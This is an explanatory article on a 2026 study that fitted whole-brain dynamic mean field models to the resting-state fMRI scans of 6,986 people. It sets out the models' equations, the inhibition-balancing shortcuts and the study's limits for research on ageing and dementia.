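# Digital brain twins of 6,986 people: how they were built and what they show about ageing, dementia and environment

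## What was built, and the ideas needed to follow it

A digital brain twin is a computer model of brain activity whose parameters researchers have fitted to one person's brain scan. On 23 November 2026 an international team announced that it had built one for each of 6,986 people aged 18 to 100 in 16 countries, and published the work in the journal *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. Each twin simulates 90 connected regions of the brain. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the study's leaders works, said in its press release that the work took more than three million simulations and nearly two years of computation. That is an average of about 430 simulations per person.

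Rubén Herzog and Agustín Ibáñez led the team. Herzog works on the mathematics of whole-brain models at IFISC, an institute for physics and complex systems in Mallorca, and is also a professor of psychology at the University of the Balearic Islands. According to IFISC's *A new mathematical model endows Digital Twins of the human brain*, the twins run on a model Herzog and other colleagues describe in a separate paper. Ibáñez studies dementia and how living conditions affect the ageing brain, and holds posts in Santiago, Buenos Aires and Dublin.

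Researchers have long compared brain scans by age, diagnosis and environment. The digital twin study first fits a model to each scan, then compares the models. It adds this step because there are limits to what a scanner can record.

### What the scanner records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When the neurons in a patch of brain become more active, nearby vessels widen and bring in more oxygen-rich blood than the neurons use up. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, disturbs a magnetic field more once it has given up its oxygen, so the fresh blood makes the signal from that patch slightly stronger. This blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal peaks roughly five seconds after the neural activity that causes it, whereas neurons communicate with one another within thousandths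 of a second. A scanner typically takes one image of the whole brain every second or two, so much neural activity is over before the next image.

The twins were built from resting-state scans, in which the participant lies still for some minutes without doing a task. This suits a study that includes people with dementia, who may not manage a memory test inside a scanner but can often lie quietly. The brain remains active at rest. The BOLD signal in each region rises and falls, and the signals in certain regions rise and fall together.

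Functional connectivity puts numbers on that drifting together. Write x_i for the BOLD signal of region i over the course of the scan. The functional connectivity between regions i and j is then the ordinary correlation

r_ij = cov(x_i, x_j) / (σ_i σ_j),

where cov is the covariance of the two signals and σ is the standard deviation of each. A value of 1 means that the two signals rise and fall in step, 0 that they have no linear relation, and −1 that one rises as the other falls. With 90 regions there are 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 such pairs, and the full table of them serves as a compact portrait of one person's brain at rest.

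Structural connectivity is a table of the same shape that holds the estimated strengths of the nerve-fibre links between regions. Researchers usually get it from diffusion MRI, a scan that measures how water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along a bundle of fibres than across it, so software can trace the probable routes of the bundles. The tracing does not show which way signals travel along a link, and it makes errors where bundles cross.

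A map of the brain's fibres is like a road map, and measurements of its regions' signals are like traffic counts. Traffic in two towns may rise and fall together because a road joins them, or because both send commuters to a third town. Likewise, two brain regions with no direct link can have closely correlated signals. The correlations also change between waking and sleep, while the fibres stay the same.

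### One signal, many possible causes

Some neurons excite others, making them more likely to fire, mostly by releasing the chemical glutamate. Other neurons inhibit them, making them less likely to fire, mostly by releasing GABA (gamma-aminobutyric acid). The relation between the two effects is called the excitation-inhibition balance, and the brain must keep it within limits. IFISC describes the two extremes as hyperexcitability, an uncontrolled surge of activity that can cause epileptic seizures or damage tissue, and quiescence, in which activity almost stops.

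Functional MRI does not measure this balance. Inhibitory neurons also use energy, so a rise in the BOLD signal does not show which kind of neuron was active.

Suppose the correlation between two regions is lower in a 75-year-old patient than in a healthy person of the same age. The table of correlations cannot show which of several possible causes is responsible. The fibres between the regions may have thinned, inhibition inside one of them may have strengthened so that signals from the other have less effect, or the neurons may have become noisier. The neurons may also be working as before while the blood vessels have stiffened, which happens with age and changes the BOLD signal by itself.

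Researchers can test competing explanations against one another using a model that generates the signal. The model simulates neural activity, passes it along the links between regions and calculates the BOLD signal that would follow. Researchers can weaken the links in the model and see what correlations result, then restore the links and strengthen inhibition instead. If only one of these changes reproduces the patient's pattern, that is a reason to favour that explanation.

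张 (2026), in *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, goes further and credits the new model with solving the problem of linking brain signals to biological processes. That seems too strong, because a model can test only the processes that its equations contain. And if two different settings reproduce a scan equally well, the scan can't be used to choose between them. Modellers use the term identifiability for whether the data single out one set of parameter values or fit many sets about equally well. How much a twin's parameters reveal about the person's biology depends heavily on identifiability.

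Each participant has a resting-state scan, which yields a BOLD signal for each of the 90 regions. The researchers run the model, compare its simulated signals with the real ones, and adjust the parameters until the two agree as closely as possible. They then use the fitted model to estimate quantities that the scanner did not record. 张 lists the level of neural activity, its variability and the balance of excitation and inhibition. Finally, they compare these estimates across thousands of people who differ in age, sex, diagnosis and surroundings.

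### What a twin is not

The digital twins in the November study reproduce a few minutes of resting brain activity. They receive no sensory input and perform no task. This is much less than the term "digital twin" can mean in popular writing. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026), published some weeks before the study was announced, describes a digital twin as something that would recreate a single brain and keep its ability to learn, adapt and respond like the original.

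Ibáñez describes the models more narrowly than some headlines do. Gladys Vázquez (2026), in *Crean copias digitales de los cerebros de casi 7.000 personas*, based on reports from the Spanish news agency EFE, calls them digital copies, but quotes Ibáñez as saying that the team adjusts each model until it reproduces "aspects" of the participant's brain activity. Alberto Vazquez (2026), in *Crean gemelos digitales de casi 7 mil cerebros para estudiar el envejecimiento*, reports that the researchers also said the models are not exact copies of a human mind and give no access to thoughts or memories.

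The model is too coarse to contain memories. The human cerebral cortex alone has about 16 billion neurons, so each of the model's 90 regions represents roughly 180 million of them. Memories differ in the connections among individual neurons, which the model does not represent.

A brain twin also differs from the artificial neural networks behind chatbots and image generators, despite the similar vocabulary. Training a neural network on many examples sets millions or billions of internal numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. For a brain twin, researchers write the equations in advance, using what physiologists know about populations of neurons, and fit only certain parameters to the scan. These parameters have biological or at least physical meanings. For example, global coupling, which will come up again, scales the strength of all the links between regions at once. The approach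 is attractive because a difference between two people's parameters can be read as a claim about biology that other scientists can check. However, a twin can only produce patterns that its equations allow, whereas a neural network with enough data can pick up patterns that nobody thought of.

### The diagnoses

The study compares healthy participants with people diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal degeneration. Dementia is a decline in thinking severe enough to interfere with daily life, and several diseases cause it.

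Alzheimer's disease is the most common of them, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026). It is marked by abnormal protein deposits, with plaques of beta amyloid between neurons and tangles of tau inside them. Neurons die as the disease advances, and memory for recent events usually suffers first. The Alzheimer's Association divides the disease into six stages, and the first two have no symptoms. Changes in the brain may begin as much as 20 years before symptoms do. Some older participants in a healthy comparison group may well have undetected early Alzheimer's disease, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

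Mild cognitive impairment falls between the decline of normal ageing and the more serious decline of dementia, according to the Health Journalism Glossary. People who have it struggle with memory, language or judgment, but not enough to disrupt their everyday activities much. Some go on to develop dementia, some never get worse, and a few recover. The diagnosis is clinical, which the Alzheimer's Association describes as a doctor's best professional judgment about the reason for a person's symptoms. If a positron emission tomography (PET) scan or a test of spinal fluid also shows abnormal amyloid, the diagnosis becomes mild cognitive impairment due to Alzheimer's disease. Without such a test, a group with this diagnosis is likely to include people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, people with some other disease and people whose symptoms will pass. 张 and Alberto Vazquez both mention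 the diagnosis, but neither says whether the participants had these tests.

Frontotemporal degeneration is a group of dementias that first damage the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, and the temporal lobes, at the sides of the head. It is much rarer than Alzheimer's disease and tends to start earlier, often before 65. In one form, behaviour changes first, and a considerate person becomes tactless or impulsive, or loses interest in family and work. In other forms, language problems come first, and the person loses the meaning of words or can no longer put a sentence together. Because memory may remain fairly good for some time, doctors can mistake the disease for depression or another psychiatric illness. It is a useful contrast with Alzheimer's disease in the twin study because the damage begins in different places, and a model with 90 separate regions should be able to represent that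 difference.

### The exposome

People in different countries differ in much more than age and disease. Most of the other differences belong to the exposome, which is all of a person's environmental and social exposures over life. Environmental health researchers coined the term as a counterpart to the genome. Ibáñez (2025), in *The physical and social exposome in brain health and dementia*, includes exposures from conception onward, both physical ones such as air pollution, toxins, infections, diet and climate, and social ones such as family environment, education and socioeconomic status.

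Unlike an ordinary list of risk factors, the idea covers how factors combine. Poor air may do more harm to someone who also has little money and no doctor within reach, and a study that examines air alone would miss this. *Aging Brains*, an introduction for lay readers from the communications site of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping (OHBM), adds that these factors vary from place to place. A sample from one wealthy country would contain little of that variation, which is a good reason to include participants from 16 countries.

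No study can record everything that has happened to a person since conception, so researchers choose exposures for which data exist. The digital twin study examined ten domains, according to 张, with indicators that include air pollution and the quality of soil and water. Such indicators often describe the place where people live better than what any one resident has breathed or drunk.

### What the team shared

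Outside researchers can check some of this. According to Trinity College Dublin's release and 张, the team has shared its code and model parameters. Alberto Vazquez reports that it has also shared the data and more than three million simulations. His report appeared on a Mexican science site that credits it to another outlet, so the shorter list is safer to rely on.

With the code and the fitted parameters, another group can run any of the 6,986 twins again, change a parameter and see how the simulated activity changes. The group would also need the person's scan, or at least the table of correlations computed from it, to check whether a twin resembles that person or to repeat the fitting and see whether it gives the same parameters. It is unclear from Vazquez's report whether "data" means the scans, the correlation tables or only the models' output. Brain scans are medical records, and participants'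 consent often limits who may have them.

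## The equations that simulate a brain

The twins use an extended version of the dynamic mean field model (DMF), a whole-brain model in which every region has one population of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. Six equations describe each region's activity, and a few more convert that activity into a simulated BOLD signal. The constants below are from the standard DMF. The twins' version adds a rule by which each region adjusts its own inhibition during the simulation, and some of its constants may differ.

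Researchers can choose from several whole-brain models. In *Recent Progress in Brain Network Models for Medical Applications* (2024), Ye, Zhang and colleagues also describe the Jansen–Rit model, which has three populations of neurons per region and reproduces rhythms in electrical recordings from the scalp, and the Epileptor, which simulates seizures. Herzog, Mediano and colleagues explain in *Neural mass modeling for the masses* (2024) that choosing a model involves a trade-off between simplicity and realism. The simplest models treat each region as an abstract oscillator. They run fast and are easy to tune, but they don't include inhibitory neurons, so researchers can't use them to estimate the influence of those neurons. The DMF runs more slowly, but its terms represent currents, receptors and firing rates.

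### From 2,000 neurons to two variables

The DMF is derived from a model of how monkeys make decisions. In the experiments behind that model, a monkey watched moving dots and reported their main direction with an eye movement. Certain neurons in its parietal cortex fired faster and faster for several hundred milliseconds before it chose. A model with 2,000 simulated neurons reproduced most of these findings but was too complicated to analyse thoroughly. *A Recurrent Network Mechanism of Time Integration in Perceptual Decisions* (Wong and Wang, 2006) reduced it to two variables.

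They began by replacing each population of similar neurons with a single unit. Each neuron in a large, uniform population receives many small inputs, whose sum behaves like a constant plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The constant and the size of the noise are the same for every neuron, so all the neurons have the same average firing rate, even though they fire at different moments. One equation for that rate can therefore represent the whole population. This reduced the model from 2,000 neurons to four populations with 11 variables.

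The averaging works best when the neurons fluctuate independently, because independent fluctuations largely cancel. If the neurons start to fire together, the shared part of their fluctuations remains in the average no matter how many neurons there are, and the equation for a typical neuron becomes less accurate.

Wong and Wang then simplified the model using differences in how fast receptors act. A neuron that fires releases chemicals that open channels in the receiving neuron, and current flows until the channels close. One of these chemicals, glutamate, acts on two main kinds of receptor, AMPA and NMDA. Without further input, the effect of AMPA receptors falls to about 37% of its starting value in 2 milliseconds, which is called its time constant. The time constant is 10 milliseconds for GABA receptors and 100 for NMDA receptors. Because the AMPA and GABA receptors settle before the NMDA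 receptors change noticeably, Wong and Wang treated the faster receptors as settled at every moment and kept one NMDA variable for each of the two populations that represent the two choices. They also fixed the firing rate of a third excitatory population at two spikes per second (2 Hz) and approximated the response of the inhibitory neurons with a straight line.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the reduction. Mean-field theory, the mathematics behind the averaging, gives the steady levels of activity but no systematic method for deriving how activity moves between them. The researchers had to assume a form for those movements, so the model's steady levels have a firmer basis than its timing.

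Deco, Ponce-Alvarez and colleagues (2013), in *Resting-State Functional Connectivity Emerges from Structurally and Dynamically Shaped Slow Linear Fluctuations*, modelled a whole cortex with such units, using one equation for each of 66 regions. They also simulated the same cortex with spiking neurons. The tables of functional connectivity from the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. The researchers call the tables extremely similar, though this correlation leaves about a third of the variation in one table unaccounted for by the other. Running the spiking model at 28 settings took a month on a powerful workstation, while running the reduced model at 270 settings took a couple of hours.

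The 2013 model combined excitation and inhibition in a single equation. Deco, Ponce-Alvarez and colleagues (2014) gave each region a separate inhibitory population in *How Local Excitation–Inhibition Ratio Impacts the Whole Brain Dynamics*. Later papers mostly use this version, and this section describes it.

### The six equations

The equations form a loop. Input current determines how fast a population fires, firing opens receptor channels, and open channels let in more current, in the same region and in others.

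The current into the excitatory population of region i, in nanoamperes (nA), is

I_E = W_E I_0 + w J_NMDA S_E + G J_NMDA Σ_j C_ij S_E,j − J_i S_I.

The index j runs over the other regions, and everything else belongs to region i. The first term is a constant background current, I_0, which stands for all input the model does not represent. W_E is a scaling factor, equal to 1 here.

The second term describes how the population excites itself. S_E is its synaptic gating variable, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is roughly the fraction of NMDA channels that the population's firing keeps open. J_NMDA converts that fraction into a current, and w somewhat strengthens the connections within the population.

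The third term is the input from the rest of the brain. C_ij is the entry for regions i and j in the table of structural connectivity, and S_E,j is the gating variable of region j. The sum Σ_j adds up the input from all the other regions, and the global coupling G multiplies the total. The table used in 2014 was an average over five men. For their 90-region model, Herzog and colleagues averaged over 16 healthy adults with a mean age of about 25. The size of the entries varies with the scans and software used to make the table, and a table with more regions usually gives each region a larger total. A value of G can therefore be interpreted only together with its table, and a G of 2 in one paper may describe weaker coupling than a G of 1 in another.

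The last term is local inhibition. S_I is the gating variable for the GABA receptors, and J_i is how strongly the inhibitory population of region i acts on the excitatory population in the same region. Apart from the fibre links, J_i is the only quantity in the standard model that differs between regions.

The current into the inhibitory population is simpler:

I_I = W_I I_0 + J_NMDA S_E − S_I.

The input to the inhibitory neurons consists of a weaker background current, excitation from the same region, and inhibition from the inhibitory population itself. It includes no sum over other regions, so signals from elsewhere can reach these neurons only by first raising the activity of the excitatory neurons beside them.

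The third and fourth equations turn current into firing rate. They have the same form for both populations, with different constants:

r = g (I − I_thr) / (1 − exp[−d g (I − I_thr)]).

Here r is the firing rate in hertz, g is the gain, I_thr is the threshold current and d sets how sharply the curve bends. Well above the threshold, the exponential almost vanishes and r ≈ g (I − I_thr), a straight line. Well below it, the rate falls towards zero. In between, the curve bends smoothly because noise makes a real neuron fire occasionally even when its average input is below the threshold. At the threshold, the formula gives 0/0, but its limit is 1/d, or 6.25 Hz for the excitatory population.

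Wong and Wang obtained these constants by fitting the formula to a standard model of a single neuron receiving noisy input. They report that the fit is particularly accurate when the noise is large and the neuron fires at moderate rates.

The last two equations describe how the gating variables change over time:

dS_E/dt = −S_E/τ_E + (1 − S_E) γ r_E + σν(t)

dS_I/dt = −S_I/τ_I + r_I + σν(t).

The first term on the right of each equation is decay, since open channels close with time constant τ. The second is the effect of new spikes. For the excitatory population, it includes the factor 1 − S_E, because spikes can open only channels that are still closed, and γ sets how effective each spike is. The GABA equation lacks the factor limiting channel opening, which makes little difference at low firing rates. The final term is noise, where ν(t) is a random number drawn independently for each population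 at each step and σ sets the size of the noise.

Without noise, the model would settle into a fixed state, with no fluctuations to correlate. In the resting model, each region's own noise spreads along the links to other regions, which produces functional connectivity.

Deco and colleagues, Herzog and colleagues, and Gatica, Rosas and colleagues (*High-order functional redundancy in ageing explained via alterations in the connectome*, 2022) all use the following constants.

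| Constant | Excitatory population | Inhibitory population |
|---|---|---|
| Background current, I_0 | 0.382 nA | 0.382 nA |
| Scaling of the background, W | 1 | 0.7 |
| Gain, g | 310 per nC | 615 per nC |
| Threshold current, I_thr | 0.403 nA | 0.288 nA |
| Curvature, d | 0.16 s | 0.087 s |
| Time constant, τ | 100 ms (NMDA) | 10 ms (GABA) |
| Self-excitation, w | 1.4 | none |
| Excitatory coupling, J_NMDA | 0.15 nA | 0.15 nA |
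| Effect of a spike, γ | 0.641 | none |
| Noise, σ | 0.01 nA | 0.01 nA |

One nanocoulomb (nC) is the charge that a current of 1 nA carries in a second, so a gain of 310 per nC means 310 Hz for each additional nanoampere. The thresholds are two other constants in Wong and Wang's paper, 125 Hz and 177 Hz, divided by the gains (125/310 = 0.403 and 177/615 = 0.288). *Revealing the Relevant Spatiotemporal Scale Underlying Whole-Brain Dynamics* (Kobeleva, López-González and colleagues, 2021) gives the inhibitory gain as 310, which must be a misprint, because the paper's threshold of 0.288 nA corresponds to a gain of 615. The unit of σ is also odd, since the equations that contain it describe channels and don't include a current.

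### A worked example

Take a single region with no links to others, and suppose that the current into its excitatory population is 0.026 nA below the threshold, or about 0.377 nA. Multiplying −0.026 by the gain gives −8.06, and multiplying that by the curvature gives −1.29. The firing rate is then

r_E = −8.06 / (1 − exp(1.29)) = −8.06 / −2.63 = 3.06 Hz.

The modellers chose the background current and other constants so that excitatory neurons would fire at about 3 Hz, which is typical of these neurons in a resting cortex.

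If the firing rate stays constant, the gating variable settles where decay and opening balance. Setting dS_E/dt to zero and leaving out the noise gives

S_E = γ τ_E r_E / (1 + γ τ_E r_E).

With τ_E = 0.1 seconds, γ τ_E r_E is 0.641 × 0.1 × 3.06 = 0.196. S_E is then 0.196/1.196, or 0.164, which means that about one in six NMDA channels is open.

These open channels also supply current, and the total must still come to 0.377 nA. The background supplies 0.382 nA and self-excitation adds 1.4 × 0.15 × 0.164 = 0.034 nA, so inhibition must remove 0.039 nA. With J_i = 1, that requires S_I = 0.039, which corresponds to an inhibitory firing rate of 3.9 Hz. With the same numbers, the inhibitory population's own equations also give 3.9 Hz, so the region can remain in this state.

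If the input current rises by 0.01 nA, to 0.016 nA below the threshold, the firing rate rises to 4.1 Hz and the gating variable to 0.21. The current has increased by less than 3%, but the firing rate has increased by a third. Because the firing rate is this sensitive, the coupling between regions can push it too high.

### Why linked regions run away

If the region is linked to others whose connection strengths, multiplied by G, add up to 1, and those regions are also at rest, they send it 0.15 × 0.164 = 0.025 nA. This raises its input almost to the threshold, and its firing rate jumps to 6 Hz before local inhibition has responded. The region then sends more current to the linked regions, which fire faster and send more back. Inhibition also rises, but at its ordinary strength it offsets only part of the increase. If every region has links of this strength, the equations have no steady state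 near 3 Hz, and activity climbs until the NMDA channels are close to saturation, at about 47 Hz.

Deco and colleagues dealt with this problem in their 66-region model by using feedback inhibition control, which strengthens inhibition in each region just enough to offset the current arriving from elsewhere. The target was the state in the worked example, an average input 0.026 nA below the threshold. They simulated ten seconds of activity, computed the average input to each excitatory population, then raised J_i slightly where the input was too high and lowered it where it was too low. They repeated this until every region was within 0.005 nA of the target. Firing rates were then between 2.63 and 3.55 Hz.

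Adjusting one region changes what it sends to the others, so the procedure takes many rounds. With their table of connections, the model with feedback inhibition control has a single stable state of low activity up to G = 4.45, beyond which inhibition can no longer contain the excitation. Without this control, firing rates rise as G grows, and the model's possible states change qualitatively at G = 1.47.

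Feedback inhibition control also makes the averaging behind the model more accurate. When the researchers linked two regions made of spiking neurons, the average correlation between neurons in the same excitatory population was 0.23 without it and 0.11 with it. The firing rates of the two populations were still moderately correlated. This resembles real recordings, in which neighbouring neurons are nearly independent but distant regions have correlated activity.

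In the whole-brain model, feedback inhibition control improved the match with the functional connectivity of 24 volunteers and gave a good match over a wider range of G. The model also responded more plausibly to stimulation. The researchers applied 1,000 simulated stimuli, each to a random tenth of the regions. With feedback inhibition control, activity mostly stayed in the stimulated regions, whereas without it the best-connected regions became active almost every time, whether or not they were stimulated.

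Deco and colleagues set the model's 66 inhibition strengths by firing rate alone, without looking at the scans, and fit only G to the scans. This is a fair answer to the objection that 66 adjustable strengths would improve the fit of any model, but it doesn't show that the brain maintains its balance by adjusting inhibition. Inhibitory synapses do adapt quickly to changes in local activity, which supports the idea, though the researchers note that adjusting other local connections might work just as well. This makes it hard to infer a person's excitation-inhibition balance from a fitted model, because the value of J_i depends on the decision to adjust only inhibition.

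### The linear shortcut and FastDMF

Feedback inhibition control is slow and has to start again whenever G or the table of connections changes, so it isn't feasible for thousands of individual brains. Herzog and colleagues report that the standard scripts needed more than two months on a cluster of 32 processor cores. Kobeleva and colleagues, working with 400 regions, needed 30 days and 80 to 100 gigabytes of memory to simulate the equivalent of ten people over a range of values of G, mostly because of this procedure.

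Herzog and colleagues found that a formula can replace most of the work. Suppose that inhibition does its job and every region has the same average S_E. Because the inhibitory populations receive nothing directly from other regions, they then all have the same average S_I too. The current that arrives from elsewhere is G J_NMDA β_i S_E, where β_i is the region's total connection strength, the sum of C_ij over all j. The extra inhibition needed to cancel it is (J_i − 1) S_I. Setting the two equal gives

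J_i = 1 + α G β_i, with α = J_NMDA S_E / S_I.

A region needs extra inhibition in proportion to the strength of its links. The region in the example above, with G β_i = 1, needs a J_i of about 1.7.

Herzog and colleagues calculate from the equations that α is 0.67. They use a target firing rate of 3.4 Hz, the average for uncoupled regions in their simulations, and S_E is 0.179 at that rate. The target rate is slightly higher than the 3.06 Hz in the worked example, presumably because of noise. Firing rate rises more steeply as current increases, so upward fluctuations in current raise the average rate more than downward ones lower it.

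They then checked the formula against the slow procedure. The inhibition strengths from that procedure lay close to a straight line when plotted against β_i, and the line became steeper in proportion to G. The best-fitting α was 0.725, or 0.75 when they gave more weight to the high values of G at which the model usually matches real scans best. With strengths from the slow procedure, the model was stable over the whole range they tested, up to G = 3. With the formula, it became unstable at about G = 2.5 for α = 0.75 and at about G = 2 for α = 0.725. The derivation uses the firing rate at the average current in place of the average firing rate, an approximation that becomes less accurate as coupling grows.

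The model's stability also depends on which region gets which strength. When Herzog and colleagues shuffled the optimised strengths among the regions, or gave every region the average strength, the model became unstable once G exceeded about 0.5.

The shortcut is part of FastDMF, their free software for running the model. With the shortcut, users estimate a single number, α, instead of one inhibition strength per region. FastDMF is written in C++ and can be used from MATLAB or Python. It computes the BOLD signal while the neural simulation is running and then overwrites the firing rates, which take up about a thousand times as much memory as the BOLD signal. Memory use therefore hardly grows with the length of the simulation, and FastDMF runs in less than half the time of the earlier MATLAB program.

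FastDMF also searches for good parameter values more efficiently. Earlier programs tried every point on a grid, while FastDMF uses earlier results to choose which values to try next. With pooled scans from 13 awake volunteers, it found values of G and α in fewer than 350 rounds, whether the model divided the brain into 90 regions or 1,000. Average firing rates stayed between 3 and 4 Hz in both cases, although the search did not target a particular rate. Choosing G for one person is harder because a single scan contains much less data.

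### From neural activity to blood flow

The six equations produce firing rates and gating variables, which no scanner records. To compare the model with a scan, researchers pass its output through a second model, called Balloon–Windkessel, which describes how blood vessels respond to neural activity. It follows four quantities in each region: a signal s that widens the vessels, the inflow of blood f, the volume of blood in the veins v, and the amount of deoxyhaemoglobin q, which is haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen. The last three have the value 1 at the resting baseline. Deco and colleagues give the equations in their 2013 paper:

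ds/dt = z − κs − φ(f − 1)

df/dt = s

τ_v dv/dt = f − v^(1/a)

τ_v dq/dt = (f/ρ)[1 − (1 − ρ)^(1/f)] − q v^(1/a − 1).

Neural activity z raises the widening signal, which increases the inflow of blood. The κ term makes the signal decay, and the φ term lowers it when inflow is high. The veins swell like a balloon when more blood enters than leaves, and the constant a describes how they resist swelling. The time constant τ_v sets how quickly volume and deoxyhaemoglobin change.

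In the last equation, ρ is the fraction of the oxygen that the tissue takes out of the blood at rest. When blood flows faster, the tissue takes a smaller fraction, and the extra flow also washes deoxyhaemoglobin away, so q falls. The simulated signal is

BOLD = V_0 [k_1(1 − q) + k_2(1 − q/v) + k_3(1 − v)],

where V_0 is the share of the tissue that venous blood occupies at rest, about 2%, and k_1, k_2 and k_3 are constants.

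The published versions differ in some details. The 2014 model uses the excitatory gating variable as z, whereas FastDMF uses half the firing rate plus 3. Deco and colleagues set k_2 to 2 in 2013, and Gatica and colleagues set it to 0.2. These differences may matter little for functional connectivity, because multiplying a signal by a constant leaves its correlations unchanged.

A more serious problem is that all these papers use the same blood-flow constants for every region and every person, so their models cannot represent how blood vessels stiffen with age. When researchers fit such a model to an older person's scan, the effect of the vessels can only show up as a change in a neural parameter, such as global coupling or the strength of inhibition. Any study of ageing that kept these constants fixed would have this problem.

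The blood-flow model also discards nearly all the fine timing. Gatica and colleagues simulate eight minutes of neural activity in one-millisecond steps, and reduce the 480,000 steps for each region to 160 values of the BOLD signal. Blood vessels respond slowly, which smooths out the activity between those values. According to Deco and colleagues, only fluctuations slower than about one cycle per second reach the BOLD signal. Researchers then usually filter the real and simulated signals to keep only cycles of 10 to 100 seconds. Two simulations with quite different moment-to-moment activity can therefore produce almost the same BOLD correlations.

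Some researchers use the detail that the blood-flow step discards. Kobeleva and colleagues fitted the model to scans, then examined the simulated neural activity before that step, at resolutions from 10 milliseconds to 3 seconds. Switching between brain networks was richest at about 150 milliseconds. This is an interesting prediction, but its timing comes from the equations, above all from the 100-millisecond time constant of the NMDA receptors, and could not have come from the scans.

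### What the model leaves out

In the standard DMF, signals travel between regions instantly, whereas real signals take time, usually more along longer fibres. Deco and colleagues acknowledge that these delays probably help to shape brain activity and can produce oscillations and other complex patterns. They left delays out because including them would have complicated the model and added another unknown, the conduction speed. The model also omits AMPA receptors from the excitation within each region and assumes that the fast AMPA links between regions act instantly. These simplifications may do little harm when modelling slow BOLD fluctuations, but they would matter much more in a model of the brain's electrical rhythms.

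Errors in the table of connections carry over into the simulation. Tracing software misses many of the long fibres that join the two hemispheres, so the 2013 model produced weaker correlations between matching left and right regions than the strong ones seen in real scans. Deco and colleagues expect missing fibres to be the main reason for the imperfect fit. Their table also covered only the cortex. FastDMF uses a 90-region table that includes structures beneath the cortex, such as the thalamus, but it simulates them with the same equations, even though the thalamus has a different arrangement of excitatory and inhibitory cells.

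Every region has the same constants except J_i, although real regions differ in their cells and receptor density. This simplification is significant for dementia research because the model can represent a disease that damages one type of cell in one part of the brain only through the few parameters that researchers allow to vary. Herzog and colleagues suggest adding maps of receptors or gene activity in future versions.

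Finally, long-range links in the standard DMF reach only excitatory neurons. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* describes a model of 650 people in which these links also reach inhibitory neurons, for realism, while a separate mechanism keeps each region's excitatory firing near 4 Hz. In such a model, the inhibitory populations no longer all receive the same input when the excitatory ones are in balance, so the reasoning behind the linear shortcut would fail. A given pattern of correlations could then imply a different strength of local inhibition.

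## How each simulated region regulates itself

Feedback inhibition control and the FastDMF formula both set the strength of inhibition before a simulation starts and keep it fixed. The balance lasts only while the rest of the model stays the same. For example, if researchers simulate a drug by altering the current into the excitatory neurons, the inhibition strengths no longer match the new current.

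The isolated region from the worked example fires at about 3 Hz when J_i is 1. If a simulated drug adds 0.01 nA to the current into its excitatory neurons and J_i stays at 1, the firing rate first rises to 4.1 Hz, as before. Self-excitation then pushes it higher, and the region settles at nearly 6 Hz, almost twice its original rate.

Researchers could recalculate inhibition for every drug and dose, but they would need to know the size of the disturbance in advance and start again if it changed during the simulation. IFISC reports that earlier models often lost synchrony or crashed when researchers simulated drugs, metabolic changes or network fluctuations.

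The twins use a self-adjusting version of the DMF, the homeostatic dynamic mean field model (HDMF), which is meant to avoid these problems. "Homeostatic" means self-regulating to keep internal conditions stable, and IFISC compares the mechanism to a thermostat. Mindlin, Coronel-Oliveros and colleagues (2026) introduced the model in *The impact of homeostatic inhibitory plasticity in a generative biophysical model*, with Herzog as the supervising author.

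### The rule, step by step

IFISC describes the rule in words, without an equation. Such rules generally have the form

dJ_i/dt = η r_I (r_E − ρ),

where r_E and r_I are the firing rates of the region's excitatory and inhibitory populations, ρ is the target for the excitatory rate, and η sets how fast inhibition adapts. The HDMF's own equation may contain further terms.

The bracket makes inhibition strengthen when excitatory neurons fire above the target and weaken when they fire below it. The factor r_I makes the change faster when the inhibitory neurons are active and stops it when they are silent, much as real synapses tend to change when they are in use. Everything in the equation belongs to region i, so adjusting a region's inhibition takes no information about the rest of the brain.

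An earlier extension of the DMF also worked this way. *Multiscale dynamic mean field (MDMF) model relates resting-state brain dynamics* describes this version, which simulates glutamate and GABA concentrations as well. Its rule adjusts J_i to bring activity towards 3 Hz, the rate at which excitatory and inhibitory currents match.

In the region with the simulated drug, the excitatory neurons fire at nearly 6 Hz, and their target is about 3 Hz. The bracket in the general rule is therefore close to +3 Hz, and J_i starts to rise. The same inhibitory activity then removes more current, so the excitatory rate falls. Some NMDA channels close, which weakens self-excitation and lowers the rate further. As the excess shrinks, J_i rises more slowly.

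J_i stops rising at about 1.26. Inhibition now removes 0.049 nA instead of 0.039 nA. This increase cancels the 0.01 nA added by the drug, so the region returns to 3 Hz. If the researchers then remove the drug, inhibition is temporarily too strong, so the firing rate drops below the target, the bracket turns negative and J_i falls back to 1.

With noise, the average rate doesn't quite reach the target. J_i stops drifting when the average of r_I (r_E − ρ) is zero, which means that

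mean(r_E) = ρ − cov(r_I, r_E) / mean(r_I).

Excitatory neurons drive the inhibitory neurons beside them, so the two firing rates usually rise and fall together, which makes their covariance positive. The average excitatory rate therefore settles a little below ρ, and further below when the shared fluctuations are large.

### Slow waves

According to IFISC, the HDMF reproduces functional connectivity as accurately as the standard DMF. A rule that acts within seconds could have weakened the signal that the model has to match, because researchers calculate functional connectivity from slow changes in firing. Inhibition responds too late to affect a burst that lasts a tenth of a second, but it has time to cancel a change that lasts half a minute.

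Unlike the standard DMF, the HDMF can also generate slow waves like those of deep sleep or general anaesthesia. In IFISC's figure, the activity changes with the speed of adaptation, ranging from slow waves through irregular oscillations to the asynchronous pattern typical of wakefulness, in which activity in different regions does not rise and fall together.

A simplified calculation shows why speed can matter. Let e be the distance of the firing rate from its target, and j the distance of inhibition from its balanced value. If the firing rate responds over a time T, and each unit of inhibition lowers it by k, then

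T de/dt = −e − kj

dj/dt = ae,

where a is the speed of adaptation. When 4akT is less than 1, a disturbance dies away smoothly. When it is greater than 1, inhibition is still rising as the firing rate passes its target, so the rate overshoots, inhibition falls again and the region swings back and forth. In this simplified version the swings fade, and something else, such as noise, must keep them going. The full model has noise, links between regions and curved responses, so the calculation can't establish which speeds produce its slow waves, and IFISC doesn't specify them.

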